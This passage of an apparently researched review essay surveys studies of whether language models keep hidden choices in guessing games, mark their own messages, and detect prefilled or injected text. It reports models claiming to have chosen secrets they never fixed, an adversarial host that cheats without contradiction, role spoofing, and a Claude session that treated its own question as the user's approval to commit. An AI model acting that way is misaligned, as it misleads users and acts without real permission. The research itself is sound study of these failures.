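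This lets them separate two kinds of failure. In external inconsistency, the model's public answers contradict each other. In implicit inconsistency, the most probable option changes during the game, although every public answer fits both the old option and the new one. For example, a model that has told the player only that the animal is a bear might first report a polar bear and later a panda. The researchers' drift rate is the number of changes in the reported option divided by the number of turns.

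| Model | Drift rate, secret number | Drift rate, secret object or other entity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

Most of the models changed their reported option at least once in every game. GPT-4o's public answers contained no contradictions, according to the model that judged them, so a player would have had no sign of any change.

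Luo and colleagues also tried to train the drift away in Qwen2.5-14B. They penalised the model for moving away from its first reply to the probe question, using the loss

L = Σₜ [α · KL(Pₜ ‖ P_initial) + β · CEₜ].

P_initial holds the ten probabilities from the first probe, and Pₜ holds those from turn t. The KL divergence between them is zero if they match and grows as they move further apart. CE is the cross-entropy loss on the probe replies, and α and β weight the two losses. Training with the KL penalty alone cut the drift rate from 37% to 14%, compared with 32% for cross-entropy alone.

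The model trained with the KL penalty still gave contradictory public answers in every game, as it had before training. Cross-entropy alone barely reduced the drift but cut the share of games with contradictions to 14%. The KL penalty seems to have taught the model to repeat its first reply to the probe question without teaching it to base its public answers on that reply.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, raises the more basic objection that the model may never have made a choice to drift from. The probe question adds new text, and the model may come up with an option only after processing it. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating such a reply as evidence of an earlier choice.

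To test this, Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and respond only with "DONE". The software inserted the "DONE" and all the answers to the player's later questions, so every run of a given game had the same text and put the model in the same state. When asked which option they had chosen, the models spread their replies over all ten. Their replies also drifted over repeated probes, as in Luo and colleagues' study. In Shkolnikov's illustration, they go from 3 to 7 to 1 to 8.

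In another version, the system message included "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." Option 8 then received about 99.9% of the answer probability, and the drift almost disappeared. When Shkolnikov asked for the value listed under the chosen index, both models gave the correct value in all 160 cases.

A third version is closer to the token game because the choice came from the model. Shkolnikov let the software randomly sample an option from the model's probabilities, then added it to the conversation. The model's later preference matched that option in about 99% of cases. The random draw determined the choice, which was then stored in the conversation text.

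If this is right, the changing replies in the original game are fresh samples, each produced for a new question, and it's misleading to call them drift or lies. Luo and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for most models, so that the software always took the most probable token, but this doesn't support their interpretation, because each turn adds text and a model with no stored choice may favour a different option after each addition. Some changes are even necessary, since a host without a secret can't consistently report 21 after saying that its number is above 50. The false statement in these games is the opening claim to have picked something, although, as Kocakir and Ugurdag note, the model may make that claim without intending to mislead anyone.

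The 99.9% figure shows that the probe question works when there is a choice to find, which makes the scattered replies in the other version more informative. It doesn't show that the model can keep a choice in mind without a written record, because the secret was hidden only from the player. The model had it in the system message and just needed to retrieve it.

### Giving the secret somewhere to go

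Private reasoning text can provide that record if the software keeps it. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, OpenAI now lets developers carry reasoning into later turns, and newer Claude models keep it by default. Baldelli and colleagues measured the difference this makes in Hangman. They also tested a private note, which a separate step rewrote after each turn and the software pasted back into the prompt. The table gives the percentage of games in which each model passed the copying test.

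| Available to the model | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Also its earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Also a private note | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

The note was usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth as long as the saved reasoning. Four existing memory systems did no better than the public conversation, with pass rates of 0–14%. They were designed to save and retrieve facts from the dialogue, so they stored things like the player's last guess and never the host's word. A private note isn't always enough. When Qwen3 32B played a patient with a secret illness, it passed in at most 20% of games even with a note, and it often named the illness.

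With a note or saved reasoning, though, the model is again rereading text. The player can't see that text, but the model and any operator with access to it can. A successful game then shows that the record works, but not whether the model could have played successfully without it.

The player also has no way of knowing that the host fixed its secret at the start. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated an "evil" host that always gives the answer leaving the most numbers possible. It never contradicts itself, but it makes games 41% longer on average. Their remedy, commit-score-reveal, takes the secret out of the model's hands:

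1. A server picks the number and a long random string, called a salt. It stores both where the model can't read them, and publishes a hash of the two together. A hash is a short fingerprint that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.
2. For each guess, ordinary code computes the score, and the model only reads it out.
3. When the game ends, the server reveals the number and the salt. The player computes the hash again and checks that it matches.

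The server can't switch numbers without changing the hash, and the salt stops the player from finding the number by hashing all 27,216 possibilities. In the Hangman game, Gemini had offered to print a hash of its word at the start. That would have let the player check the word, but it would not have kept the word available to Gemini. Commit-score-reveal solves both problems, but the server makes the commitment and the model no longer chooses anything.

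### Why an unspoken choice is still possible

In addition to their experiments, Baldelli and colleagues offer a proof that a model limited to the public conversation can't leave more than one secret possible and also answer consistently with its secret. When the host has shown only six blanks, the secret could be GALAXY or JUNGLE. If the player guesses A, the host must say yes for GALAXY and no for JUNGLE. The public text is the same in both cases, so the model's answer has the same probabilities in both and can't be reliably right.

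The proof works only if the same conversation could go with either secret. A host that always chooses "planet" needs the right answers only for "planet", while the player, who doesn't know this, still has many words to consider. GPT-OSS 120B named "planet" more often than any other word when asked to reveal its secret, although its low pass rate suggests that it wasn't consistently answering according to that word. A model could also choose a word based on the exact wording of the opening message and carry that choice forward in its KV cache without stating it in the conversation.

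Shkolnikov's experiment has the same limit. Because the states were identical across runs, the models cannot have made a different choice in each run, and the scattered replies suggest that these two models had no shared favourite that the question could elicit. Neither finding rules out an unspoken choice in a different model, or in one trained to make such a choice.

Some evidence suggests that models can represent a word they aren't writing. In one experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In certain layers, the activations on the sentence moved towards the representation of that word. They also moved towards it, but less strongly, when the models were told not to think about it. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a similar difference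 in a model that also processes images. Both instructions mention the word, so the mention alone doesn't explain the difference. However, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) found no evidence that models could control their internal representations when the researchers held the output text fixed. The prompts in the first two papers' experiments also included the word, so the results show that a model can keep an unspoken word active, but not that it can choose one.

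A direct test would need choices that vary between games without appearing in the text. An experimenter could change something irrelevant, such as the player's name, and see whether the model settles on different numbers. To show that the model had chosen a number by the time it said "DONE", a probe at that point would have to predict the number that fits its later answers, and replacing the signal for 4 with the signal for 7 would have to change those answers to match. The studies of guessing games relied on the models' answers and answer probabilities, so they don't settle whether the models had chosen a number.

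## How a model marks which earlier messages are its own

A player who has lost track of who announced 3 can honor that announcement only by accident. The agent in the token game can keep track by using the chat template's label, which identifies its announcement as an assistant message.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, distinguish two things a model might do with that label. A model has what they call a self-index if it represents assistant messages differently from all others, and self-reference if it also uses that difference to recognise its own messages. They borrow the distinction from biology. Nearly all animals process signals they produce themselves differently from outside ones, but few species pass the mirror test.

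### One text under three labels

The researchers wrote 150 short, neutral texts without "I", "you" or instructions. One begins "Ledger page Qingwu 1 lists three entries." They put each text into a conversation as an assistant message, as a user message and as a system message. The text's tokens were identical each time, so any difference in how a model processed them had to come from the label and its formatting. In the main version the text opened the conversation, and in a second version it answered a user's request. The researchers used half of the texts to fit their tools and the other half, which had different wording, to test the tools.

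They describe the residual stream at a given layer and token as

h(r) ≈ c + 1[r = A] · u + ε(r).

Here r is the message's role, which can be assistant (A), user or system. The vector c is what all three versions share, mainly the content of the text. The term 1[r = A] equals 1 for an assistant message and 0 otherwise, so the model adds the vector u, the self-index, only to assistant messages. The term ε contains any other differences between the roles.

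Later computations read the residual stream along particular directions. Along a direction w, the assistant and user versions of a text differ by w · u, apart from the ε terms. The reading depends on the source if w points along u, but is nearly the same under either label if w is at right angles to u, as it should be when the task is to find the last number in the message. A model could therefore carry the index without ever using it to answer a question about authorship.

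The formula doesn't guarantee that recognition requires the index. Suppose each of the three roles had its own offset, and the offsets were equally large. No role would stand out from the other two, but a suitable readout could still identify assistant messages. Whether models ever work like this is an empirical question.

### Three measures of the mark

The first measure uses the distances between the three versions of a text:

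R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2).

D_US is the distance between the user and system versions, and D_AU and D_AS are the distances from the assistant version to each of them. If D_US is 2, D_AU is 9 and D_AS is 11, then R_A is 0.2, which means the assistant version is much farther from the other two than they are from each other. Li and colleagues compute the same ratio for the other two roles. They count a layer as carrying the self-index if, for four fifths or more of the test texts, the assistant's ratio is lower than the other two, and a model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of the network carries it. Thirteen of 25 open-weight models had a self-index, and all 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B carried it.

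The standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because R_A is the smallest ratio whenever D_US is the shortest of the three distances. One of the three must be the shortest, so if models separated the roles arbitrarily, the assistant would still be the odd one out about a third of the time. The case for a special mark therefore depends on other evidence.

The second measure is the model's prediction of each next token within the message. The researchers used KL divergence to measure how much these predictions change when the message is labelled assistant rather than user or system, and divided that by how much they change between the user and system labels. The median ratio was 5.1 in the models that could recognise their own messages, 1.3 in those that only had the index, and 0.46 in those with neither. Nobody had asked these models about authorship, so the label was affecting their ordinary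 processing.

The distances also predict roughly how large this ratio should be. For a small difference δ between two states in the last layer, the divergence between their predictions is about ½ δᵀFδ, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to a change in each direction. The divergence grows with the square of the difference, so the ratio should be about 1/R_A², and halving R_A should quadruple it. Across the 25 models, halving R_A was associated with a roughly threefold increase in the ratio, and the margin of error includes a fourfold increase.

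The third measure tests whether the mark fades as the message goes on. It compares the difference between two versions in the last third of the message with the difference in the first third:

share kept = √(C_last / C_first),

where C is the part of the squared difference that texts with different wording have in common. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between assistant and other messages kept 99% of its size, while the difference between user and system messages kept 50%. As a further comparison, the researchers changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the text, for example from "the hospital's record" to "the school's record". That difference kept 39%. An announcement at the end of a long message should therefore still carry the mark in this model. The pattern was weaker across all the models. In those that recognised their messages, the share kept for the assistant label exceeded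 the share for the other two labels by a median of 0.14.

### Recognising a message

To test self-reference, the researchers asked each model, "Who wrote the message before this question?" and offered the assistant, the user and the system as answers. A model passed if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either user or system messages. Seven models passed, all of them among the thirteen with a self-index.

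If the two properties were unrelated, the chance of all seven falling among those thirteen would be

C(13,7) / C(25,7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004.

That calculation treats the models as independent, but two of the seven come from Alibaba and two from OpenAI, so 0.004 somewhat overstates the evidence. The threshold for passing was also low. With reasoning, gpt-oss-120b identified 97% of assistant messages and no others as its own, while EXAONE-4.0.1-32B passed with 17% of assistant messages and 5% of system messages. GLM-4.6V-Flash failed even though it carried the index at every layer. When it answered without reasoning, it identified 55% of assistant messages and up to 54% of the others as its own, so it didn't use the index for this question.

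When the text came after a user's request, as it would in a more ordinary conversation, five models recognised their own messages, and again all of those models had the index. One of them was Gemma-4-31B, which had shown neither recognition nor the index when the text opened the conversation. Whether a model has the index can therefore depend on the setting, so an experimenter would need to look for it in the token game itself.

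It's less clear why some models have the index. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B share Qwen3.8-27B's architecture but lack the index, so Li and colleagues suspect that it comes from training, perhaps reinforcement learning on agent tasks where a model must keep its own records separate from everything else. But Qwen3.8's template also puts an empty reasoning block before each earlier assistant message, which Qwen3.6's doesn't. When the researchers left the block out and had Qwen3.8-27B answer without reasoning, the index remained in only nine early layers and the probability of "you" fell from 79% to 10%. With reasoning, the model still identified 63% of assistant messages as its own.

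The templates of all seven models that passed the main test contain similar formatting, and most of the twelve models without an index lack it. This makes the formatting a strong alternative to training as an explanation for the index. But it can't fully explain the index, because phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have one without such formatting. The gpt-oss models also still claimed most assistant messages as their own when the researchers hid the extra tokens from later positions. The share fell from 77% to 61% for gpt-oss-20b and from 97% to 94% for gpt-oss-120b.

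### Removing and installing the mark

To test whether recognition depends on the mark, the researchers edited it directly. At each layer they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of the fitting texts differed most. They then changed a state x to match a donor state y along those directions only:

x ← x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ.

The columns of B are the eight directions, so xB and yB are the coordinates of the two states along them. The donor is the same text under the other label. Removal gives an assistant message the coordinates of its user version, and installation gives a user message the coordinates of its assistant version, both without changing the label.

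The table shows how often each model produced "you" before any edit, and how much of the gap between the two labels each edit closed. The last column gives the results of the same edits along eight random directions per layer.

| Model | "You" for assistant / user message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation | Random directions (removal / installation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80% / 4% | 100% | 65% | 2% / 1% |
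| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | 97% / 0% | 99% | 71% | 3% / 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% / 0% | 99% | 60% | −6% / 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% / 0% | 97% | 52% | −1% / 0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% / 9% | 130% | 126% | 36% / −4% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% / 5% | 90% | 103% | 21% / 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% / 0% | 100% | 9% | −2% / 0% |

Removal worked in every model, but installation was less reliable and barely worked in GLM-5.3-Flash. The results for MiMo and EXAONE deserve less weight because their gaps were small to begin with and random edits closed a fair part of them.

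The result is informative because copying only eight of the thousands of directions in each layer was enough to change the answer, and because the edits left other abilities alone. Copying every direction from the donor would have turned one version into the other, so the answer would have had to change. After the eight-direction edits, the models still gave the last number in the message, or the product of two unrelated numbers, correctly at least 93% of the time. In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, swapping the coordinates of user and system messages raised the rate of "you" by at most 10 points, so a general confusion about roles doesn't produce the claim.

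The edits also covered the question after the message, where a model may already be inferring who wrote it. But when the researchers edited one part of the prompt at a time in the same models, the template tokens that close the message mattered most. Those tokens come before the question, so the models seem to record who wrote the message there and use that information later.

### Who is the setter?

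An agent that has to act would have little use for a mark that only helped it answer questions about authorship. Li and colleagues therefore designed a guessing game in which nobody asks who wrote a message. Under the rules in the system message, one player, the setter, thinks of a number and the other guesses it. If it's the model's turn and the model is the guesser, it must reply only with a guess. If the model is the setter and the user hasn't guessed yet, it must reply only with "Go ahead".

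After the user suggests a round, a message labeled as either the assistant's or the user's announces, for example, "I'll be the setter. I've picked my number. The guesser gets 8 tries." The user then says "Ready" and repeats the rule for replying. If the label is assistant, "I" refers to the model and the correct reply is "Go ahead", but if the label is user, the model should guess a number.

The researchers first played eight unedited games with each model under each of two system prompts. The second prompt added a sentence telling the model to answer directly if the user asked something that wasn't a move. MiMo and EXAONE nearly always acted as the setter, whoever had made the announcement, so the researchers didn't edit them. gpt-oss-120b failed a control question under the first prompt. In the remaining combinations of model and prompt, the model acted as the setter in every unedited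 game where the assistant had made the announcement and in none where the user had.

They then played 100 games per condition (50 for GLM-5.3-Flash), using the directions fitted on the neutral texts. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model acted as the setter.

| Model | System prompt | Mark removed from assistant announcement | Mark installed in user announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
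| Qwen3.8-27B | first | 0 | +5 |
| | second | 0 | +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | first | −41 | 0 |
| | second | −4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | first | −53 | +56 |
| | second | −36 | +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | second | −100 | +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | first | −8 | +52 |
| | second | 0 | +66 |

After the researchers removed the mark, gpt-oss-120b stopped acting as the setter altogether, even though the announcement still carried the assistant label. Random directions changed the figures by at most 2 points. The researchers' directions evidently capture something that models use beyond the question used to fit them.

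The eight directions don't capture everything, though. Li and colleagues stress that in every row at least one of the two edits had the predicted effect and neither had the opposite effect. That is a lenient standard, since removal did nothing in three of the nine rows and installation did nothing in two. Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning fits worst with the view that all knowledge of authorship depends on the mark. Removal eliminated its ability to report who wrote a message, but it still acted as the setter in every game. It may have used the label, which the edit left in place, or some trace of the source outside the eight directions.

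The game resembles the token game in the ways that matter for ownership. In both, the transcript contains a first-person announcement, the correct move depends on who made it, and the experimenter can change the apparent speaker without changing the words. Moving "I will contribute 3 tokens" into a user message changes the label along with the mark. An experimenter could avoid this problem by leaving the sentence in the assistant's message and removing only the mark. If contributions then fell back to the baseline, simple copying of the numeral couldn't explain the original effect, and the "competent stranger" version of the evidence account would also be harder to defend.

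But the setter has no obligation to anyone in this game. "I'll be the setter" assigns a role, and the system message specifies what a player in that role does next. The model has no incentive to do otherwise, so it gives up nothing by following the rule, and it has made no promise that anyone could release it from. The announcement also claims that the model has picked a number, but "Go ahead" is the right reply whether or not that is true.

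The self-index is also too broad to be a commitment state by itself. It covers whole assistant messages, and the researchers measured it on descriptions of ledger pages. In an assistant message, "I will contribute 3 tokens", "I expect to contribute 3 tokens" and a remark about the weather would all carry it. The researchers did not look for a further mark that distinguishes the commitment from the other two.

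### Current speaker and other speaker

The self-index shows that some models mark assistant messages as a class, but not that they store what the assistant said separately from what the user said. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, looked for such separate storage in Qwen3-32B. They gave the model descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as patience or bravery. Their probe contained several classifiers, called slots, and learned which one to use for each character at each point in the text. One slot read the trait of the character being described, and another read the trait of the previous character. The two slots used largely unrelated directions, so a single token could carry both traits separately.

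When the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, the same two slots appeared, one for the current character and one for the previous one. Another slot read characters the current speaker had described earlier, so it read the assistant's during an assistant turn and the user's during a user turn. No slot belonged permanently to either speaker. The pattern was the same when the speakers described themselves, as in "Me: I wake at dawn without alarms". The extra slots varied between model families, so the pattern for the current and previous character is more dependable.

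Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found something similar for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they used dialogues in which the human and the assistant had different emotional states. The direction for the assistant's emotion during its own turn closely matched the direction for the human's emotion during the human's turn. The direction for the other speaker's emotion was nearly at right angles to both. Renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference, which suggests that the model uses a general scheme for dialogue rather than one reserved for itself.

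These findings are compatible with a self-index. In the formula above, the content c is the same under every label, and u is added to it. A probe that distinguishes patience from bravery would miss an offset that all assistant messages share, because the offset doesn't help distinguish the two traits. The studies also used different models, and even closely related Qwen models differ in whether they have the index.

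In the token game, speaker-relative coding might partly serve as a self-index. When the agent makes its move, it is the current speaker, so "the number this speaker announced earlier" refers to the 3 it announced itself. During another player's turn, the same code would refer to that player's number. An experimenter who looked only for a fixed "assistant said 3" direction could miss this. Even a successful probe wouldn't show that the model uses the information. Bogdan and Lindsey's probe could read a character's trait from the previous-character slot in Qwen3-32B, but they found that the model didn't use that slot to answer which character was tall.

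### When the label is wrong

The most important limit of the self-index is that it follows the role label, regardless of who wrote the text. Li and colleagues wrote every "assistant" message in their experiments, so the models that recognised these messages as their own had not produced them. A model would therefore also mark a prefilled "I will contribute 3 tokens" as its own. Recognising text that the model actually generated is a separate ability, which *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) links to how predictable the text is to the model.

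According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), models use wording and style as well as the label to identify who said what. A model might therefore be less likely to treat a prefilled promise as its own if the promise is written in an unfamiliar style than if it imitates the model's style well.

The label also gives little information about words that a model repeats for someone else. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six models. Each model invented some words and repeated others that the user supplied. After a delay without feedback, the models correctly attributed about 38% of the invented words and 76% of the supplied ones.

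*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) describes a coding session in which Claude asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" and then treated its own question as the user's approval. Dwyer suspected that the surrounding software had mislabeled the message, but other users reported similar mix-ups in different interfaces and with other models, often late in long conversations. If the software did mislabel the message, Claude may have read the label correctly and still mistaken its own words for the user's permission.

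## How a model checks a past statement against what it meant to say

If a programmer prefills "I will contribute 3 tokens", the assistant label wrongly attributes the statement to the model, but the model could still detect that something is wrong. Just before the numeral, it predicted the next token. If it gave 5 a probability of 90% and 3 a probability of 1%, traces of that prediction remain in the KV cache, and later positions can compare them with the 3 in the text.

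This comparison tests whether the words fit what the model was about to say, which is the nearest thing it has to a record of what it meant to say. It wouldn't identify who wrote the words, because a prefilled sentence that matched the prediction would pass, and a number that the software drew at random from the model's own probabilities could fail if it was unlikely.

### An odd word and an injected reason for it

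In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested whether Claude models compare what they said with what they meant to say. The user shows the model a short sentence and asks what word comes to mind. The experimenter writes the model's reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically say it was an accident.

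We can learn little from that answer alone, because the model could work out afresh that "bread" has nothing to do with the sentence. To test whether the model also consults its earlier activations, Lindsey changed those activations and left the text alone. He recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words, which gave a vector for the concept. He then reran the conversation, adding this vector to the residual stream on the tokens of the user's sentence, before the reply. Now the model often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one published example, it called its own explanation bizarre and took back the claim.

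Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and ran two comparisons to rule out simpler explanations. In the first, Lindsey injected the vector for a different word, in case any disturbance would make the model less likely to call the reply an accident. In the second, Lindsey injected the matching vector after the reply, during the question about whether it was an accident. This second injection didn't have a similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the word appeared.

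Disavowals fell most in Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and by less in many of the other Claude models. For each model, Lindsey reported the largest fall at any layer and injection strength, compared with either the rate without injection or the rate with a random word, whichever was lower. With 50 trials per setting, the best of many settings will show some fall by chance, so I wouldn't put much weight on the smaller effects. In Opus 4.1, injection reduced disavowals across a range of layers slightly over halfway through the network. Injection about two thirds of the way through, which worked best in Lindsey's other experiments, had no effect.

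Lindsey suggests that "concordance heads" could do the checking. In these attention heads, the query would represent the word in the reply and the key would represent the word the model had been about to produce, so the head would attend strongly when the two matched.

Another possible explanation is that the injection made "bread" seem like a natural association for the sentence. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence word for word, so the injection hadn't overwritten the text, but it may well have changed what the model associated with it. The model would then be checking whether the word fits the sentence as it had processed it, and it could do the same for a word from someone else. An experimenter could test this by having another speaker say "bread" and asking the model whether that speaker had made a slip. If the injection changed this answer too, the check wouldn't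 be specific to the model's own intentions.

### More certain when reading its own text

A model might also register a mismatch when nobody asks about it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for this in how certain models are about the next token. They measured entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. If a model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, H is 0.69. If it gives one of them 99%, H is about 0.06.

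In one experiment, five models answered the same 20 questions, and researchers then measured each model's entropy as it read all the answers. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. This suggests that the match between reader and writer matters, because if one model's prose were just more predictable, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on that model's text. The gap between a model's entropy on its own answers and on the others' was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1–0.4 at about 70 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which hadn't been trained as an assistant, showed no gap.

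Part of the explanation seems to be surprise. The surprise of a token is S = −log P, where P is the probability the model gave it beforehand. For the agent that expected 5, a prefilled 3 with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. To measure what surprise does, G. and Lindsey kept the context fixed, added a single token of higher or lower probability, and recorded the new entropy H′. The results roughly fitted a line:

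(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β.

When a model samples its own text, the average surprise equals H, so the first term on the right averages about zero. The slope a was similar in every setting. The constant β was near zero for web text but strongly negative in a chat, so in a chat the model grew more certain even after a token that was as surprising as expected. Steering the model towards its internal representation of high surprise raised its entropy, and steering it towards low surprise lowered it.

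As training continues, a model's lower entropy on its own text appears to depend less on the assistant label. After the first stage of assistant training, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model had lower entropy on its own text only in assistant messages. After the next stage, which trains on preferences between answers, it also had lower entropy on its own text in user messages and in text without a chat template. The self-index, by contrast, depends only on the assistant label.

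### Changing the question after the answer

G. and Lindsey also studied what the model was planning to talk about. They wrote eight pairs of prompts, each with an open prompt, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting," and a specific one, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting." The other pairs covered sports, chemical elements, art forms, technologies, historical figures, philosophers and inventions. In 50 replies to each open prompt, the assistant-trained model covered fewer topics than the base model in all eight domains, and repeated its most common topic more often.

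They conclude that the model settles on a topic before its first token. The counts fit that, but they would look the same if the model had a strong preference for one food that took effect only when it reached the food's name. Prefills provide better evidence. When the inserted words "Haggis is" began a reply to the open prompt, the model had higher entropy over the rest of the reply than when the same words began a reply to "Describe haggis". This happened in every domain, but the base model showed the reverse.

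The most direct evidence comes from patching. G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. The model had to answer the question, review its answer, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled". They then replaced the KV cache entries for the user's open prompt with entries from the specific prompt. They could do this after the model had finished its answer, so the answer stayed unchanged.

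| What the model had answered | Verdict before the patch | Verdict after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| A topic it chose freely | Not prefilled | "Prefilled" in 8 of 8 domains at some patching time, and in 5 of 8 at the earliest |
| A prefilled topic, such as haggis | "Prefilled", with a probability of 0.56–0.99 | Probability below 0.01 in four domains and 0.16 in the fifth |

The second row covers only the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection. It is also lenient to count a domain as a success if patching worked at any of the times tried. But patching in "Describe haggis" moved the verdicts for a freely chosen food and for haggis in opposite directions, so the patch didn't just make the model more likely to report a prefill.

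The model's stated reasons are less reliable than its verdicts. In an unpatched run, it correctly judged that its opening was prefilled, and gave as its reason that the opening was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". But the patches flipped verdicts without changing a word of the answer, so tone can't explain the flips.

G. and Lindsey interpret the user tokens as storing the model's intended topic, which the model later compares with its answer. But the patch replaced everything the model had stored about the question, including the fact that the user had asked about haggis. Even someone who didn't know what the model had intended could see that an answer about pizza is a strange reply to "Describe haggis", so the model may have compared its answer with the apparent question instead. This objection applies less to Lindsey's experiment with "bread", because the model could still read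 the original sentence correctly. To settle the haggis case, a researcher would need to change only the signal for the favoured topic and check that the model could still repeat the question.

The patching experiment also shows that the verdict doesn't depend on the same signal as the model's certainty. G. and Lindsey split the patch's effect on the attention outputs into two parts, one along the directions for surprise and entropy and the other containing the rest. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the second reproduced the full flip. They may have missed some other representation of surprise, but the late patches also support their conclusion, because by then the model had already processed every token of its answer and any surprise it caused. The model seems to make the explicit comparison only when it needs a verdict.

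### How often frontier models notice

"Bread" is an easy case, since almost any alternative would fit better. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used less obvious edits in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They wrote 1,527 harmless preference questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those where a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings. They then inserted text into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier turn, and asked the model whether any of the assistant's text had come from someone else.

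A model that objects to inserted text may have recognised it as foreign or may just disagree with it. The researchers separated these possibilities in two ways. They recorded detection (whether the model flagged the insertion) separately from resistance (whether it moved away from the inserted opinion). They also compared insertions that argued against the model's usual preference with insertions that argued for it.

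Disagreement affected resistance much more than detection. In all eight models, the odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the inserted text opposed the model's preference. If a model resists 10% of the insertions it agrees with, an odds ratio of 6.5 means it resists about 42% of those it disagrees with. In the four models that detected insertions better than chance, the odds of detection were only about 1.7 to 3.7 times higher for text the model disagreed with, which would raise a 10% detection rate to 16–29%. In one of the four, this difference could have been due to chance. Disagreement therefore contributes to detection but does not fully explain it.

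Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 35% of opposing insertions in its reasoning, its best result, but only 9% of fabricated earlier turns, which are the closest equivalent to a prefilled announcement in the token game. It never flagged unaltered text. A stronger prompt raised detection in its reasoning to 95%, so the lower figures partly reflect how the researchers asked. Warning models about possible prefills before they replied also raised detection, but it made them disown more of their genuine text.

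Style was a major cue for detecting inserted reasoning. When the researchers had a different model reword that reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it far more often, but their resistance hardly changed. Imitating the target model's own style reduced detection. This fits *Style, Not Self* (2026), which found that models performed near chance when asked whether they had written a piece of code (balanced accuracy 49–58%). GPT-5 claimed none of 1,668 items as its own, while Grok and Gemini claimed 58–97%. But G. found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could identify its own prose from a sentence or two with very high accuracy, so the result depends on the model and the kind of text.

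Wang and colleagues found that in longer agent transcripts, models also relied on cues unrelated to authorship. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim coding work as their own when it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident. Claude also denied writing 88% of the transcripts that contained seriously harmful actions, but the researchers had no comparable transcripts that it had written, so they can't tell whether it recognized that the work wasn't its own or just disliked the content.

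To address this, they also replaced single assistant turns in otherwise identical conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished replaced turns from originals with an AUROC of 0.80. But when the researchers merely told models to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

### Introspection or a reaction to something odd

Lindsey describes the "bread" result as introspection because the model's report depends on an internal state that the model couldn't infer from its own output. Most of the dispute over this claim concerns a different experiment in the same paper. Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. When nothing was injected, they never claimed to notice a thought.

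Injection may make models more willing to say yes. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. A strong injection in the earliest layer raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on questions about injected thoughts, and by 3.22 on questions like whether humans can breathe underwater. But the same model could identify which of ten sentences had received the injection with up to 88% accuracy, and a general lean towards "yes" can't explain that.

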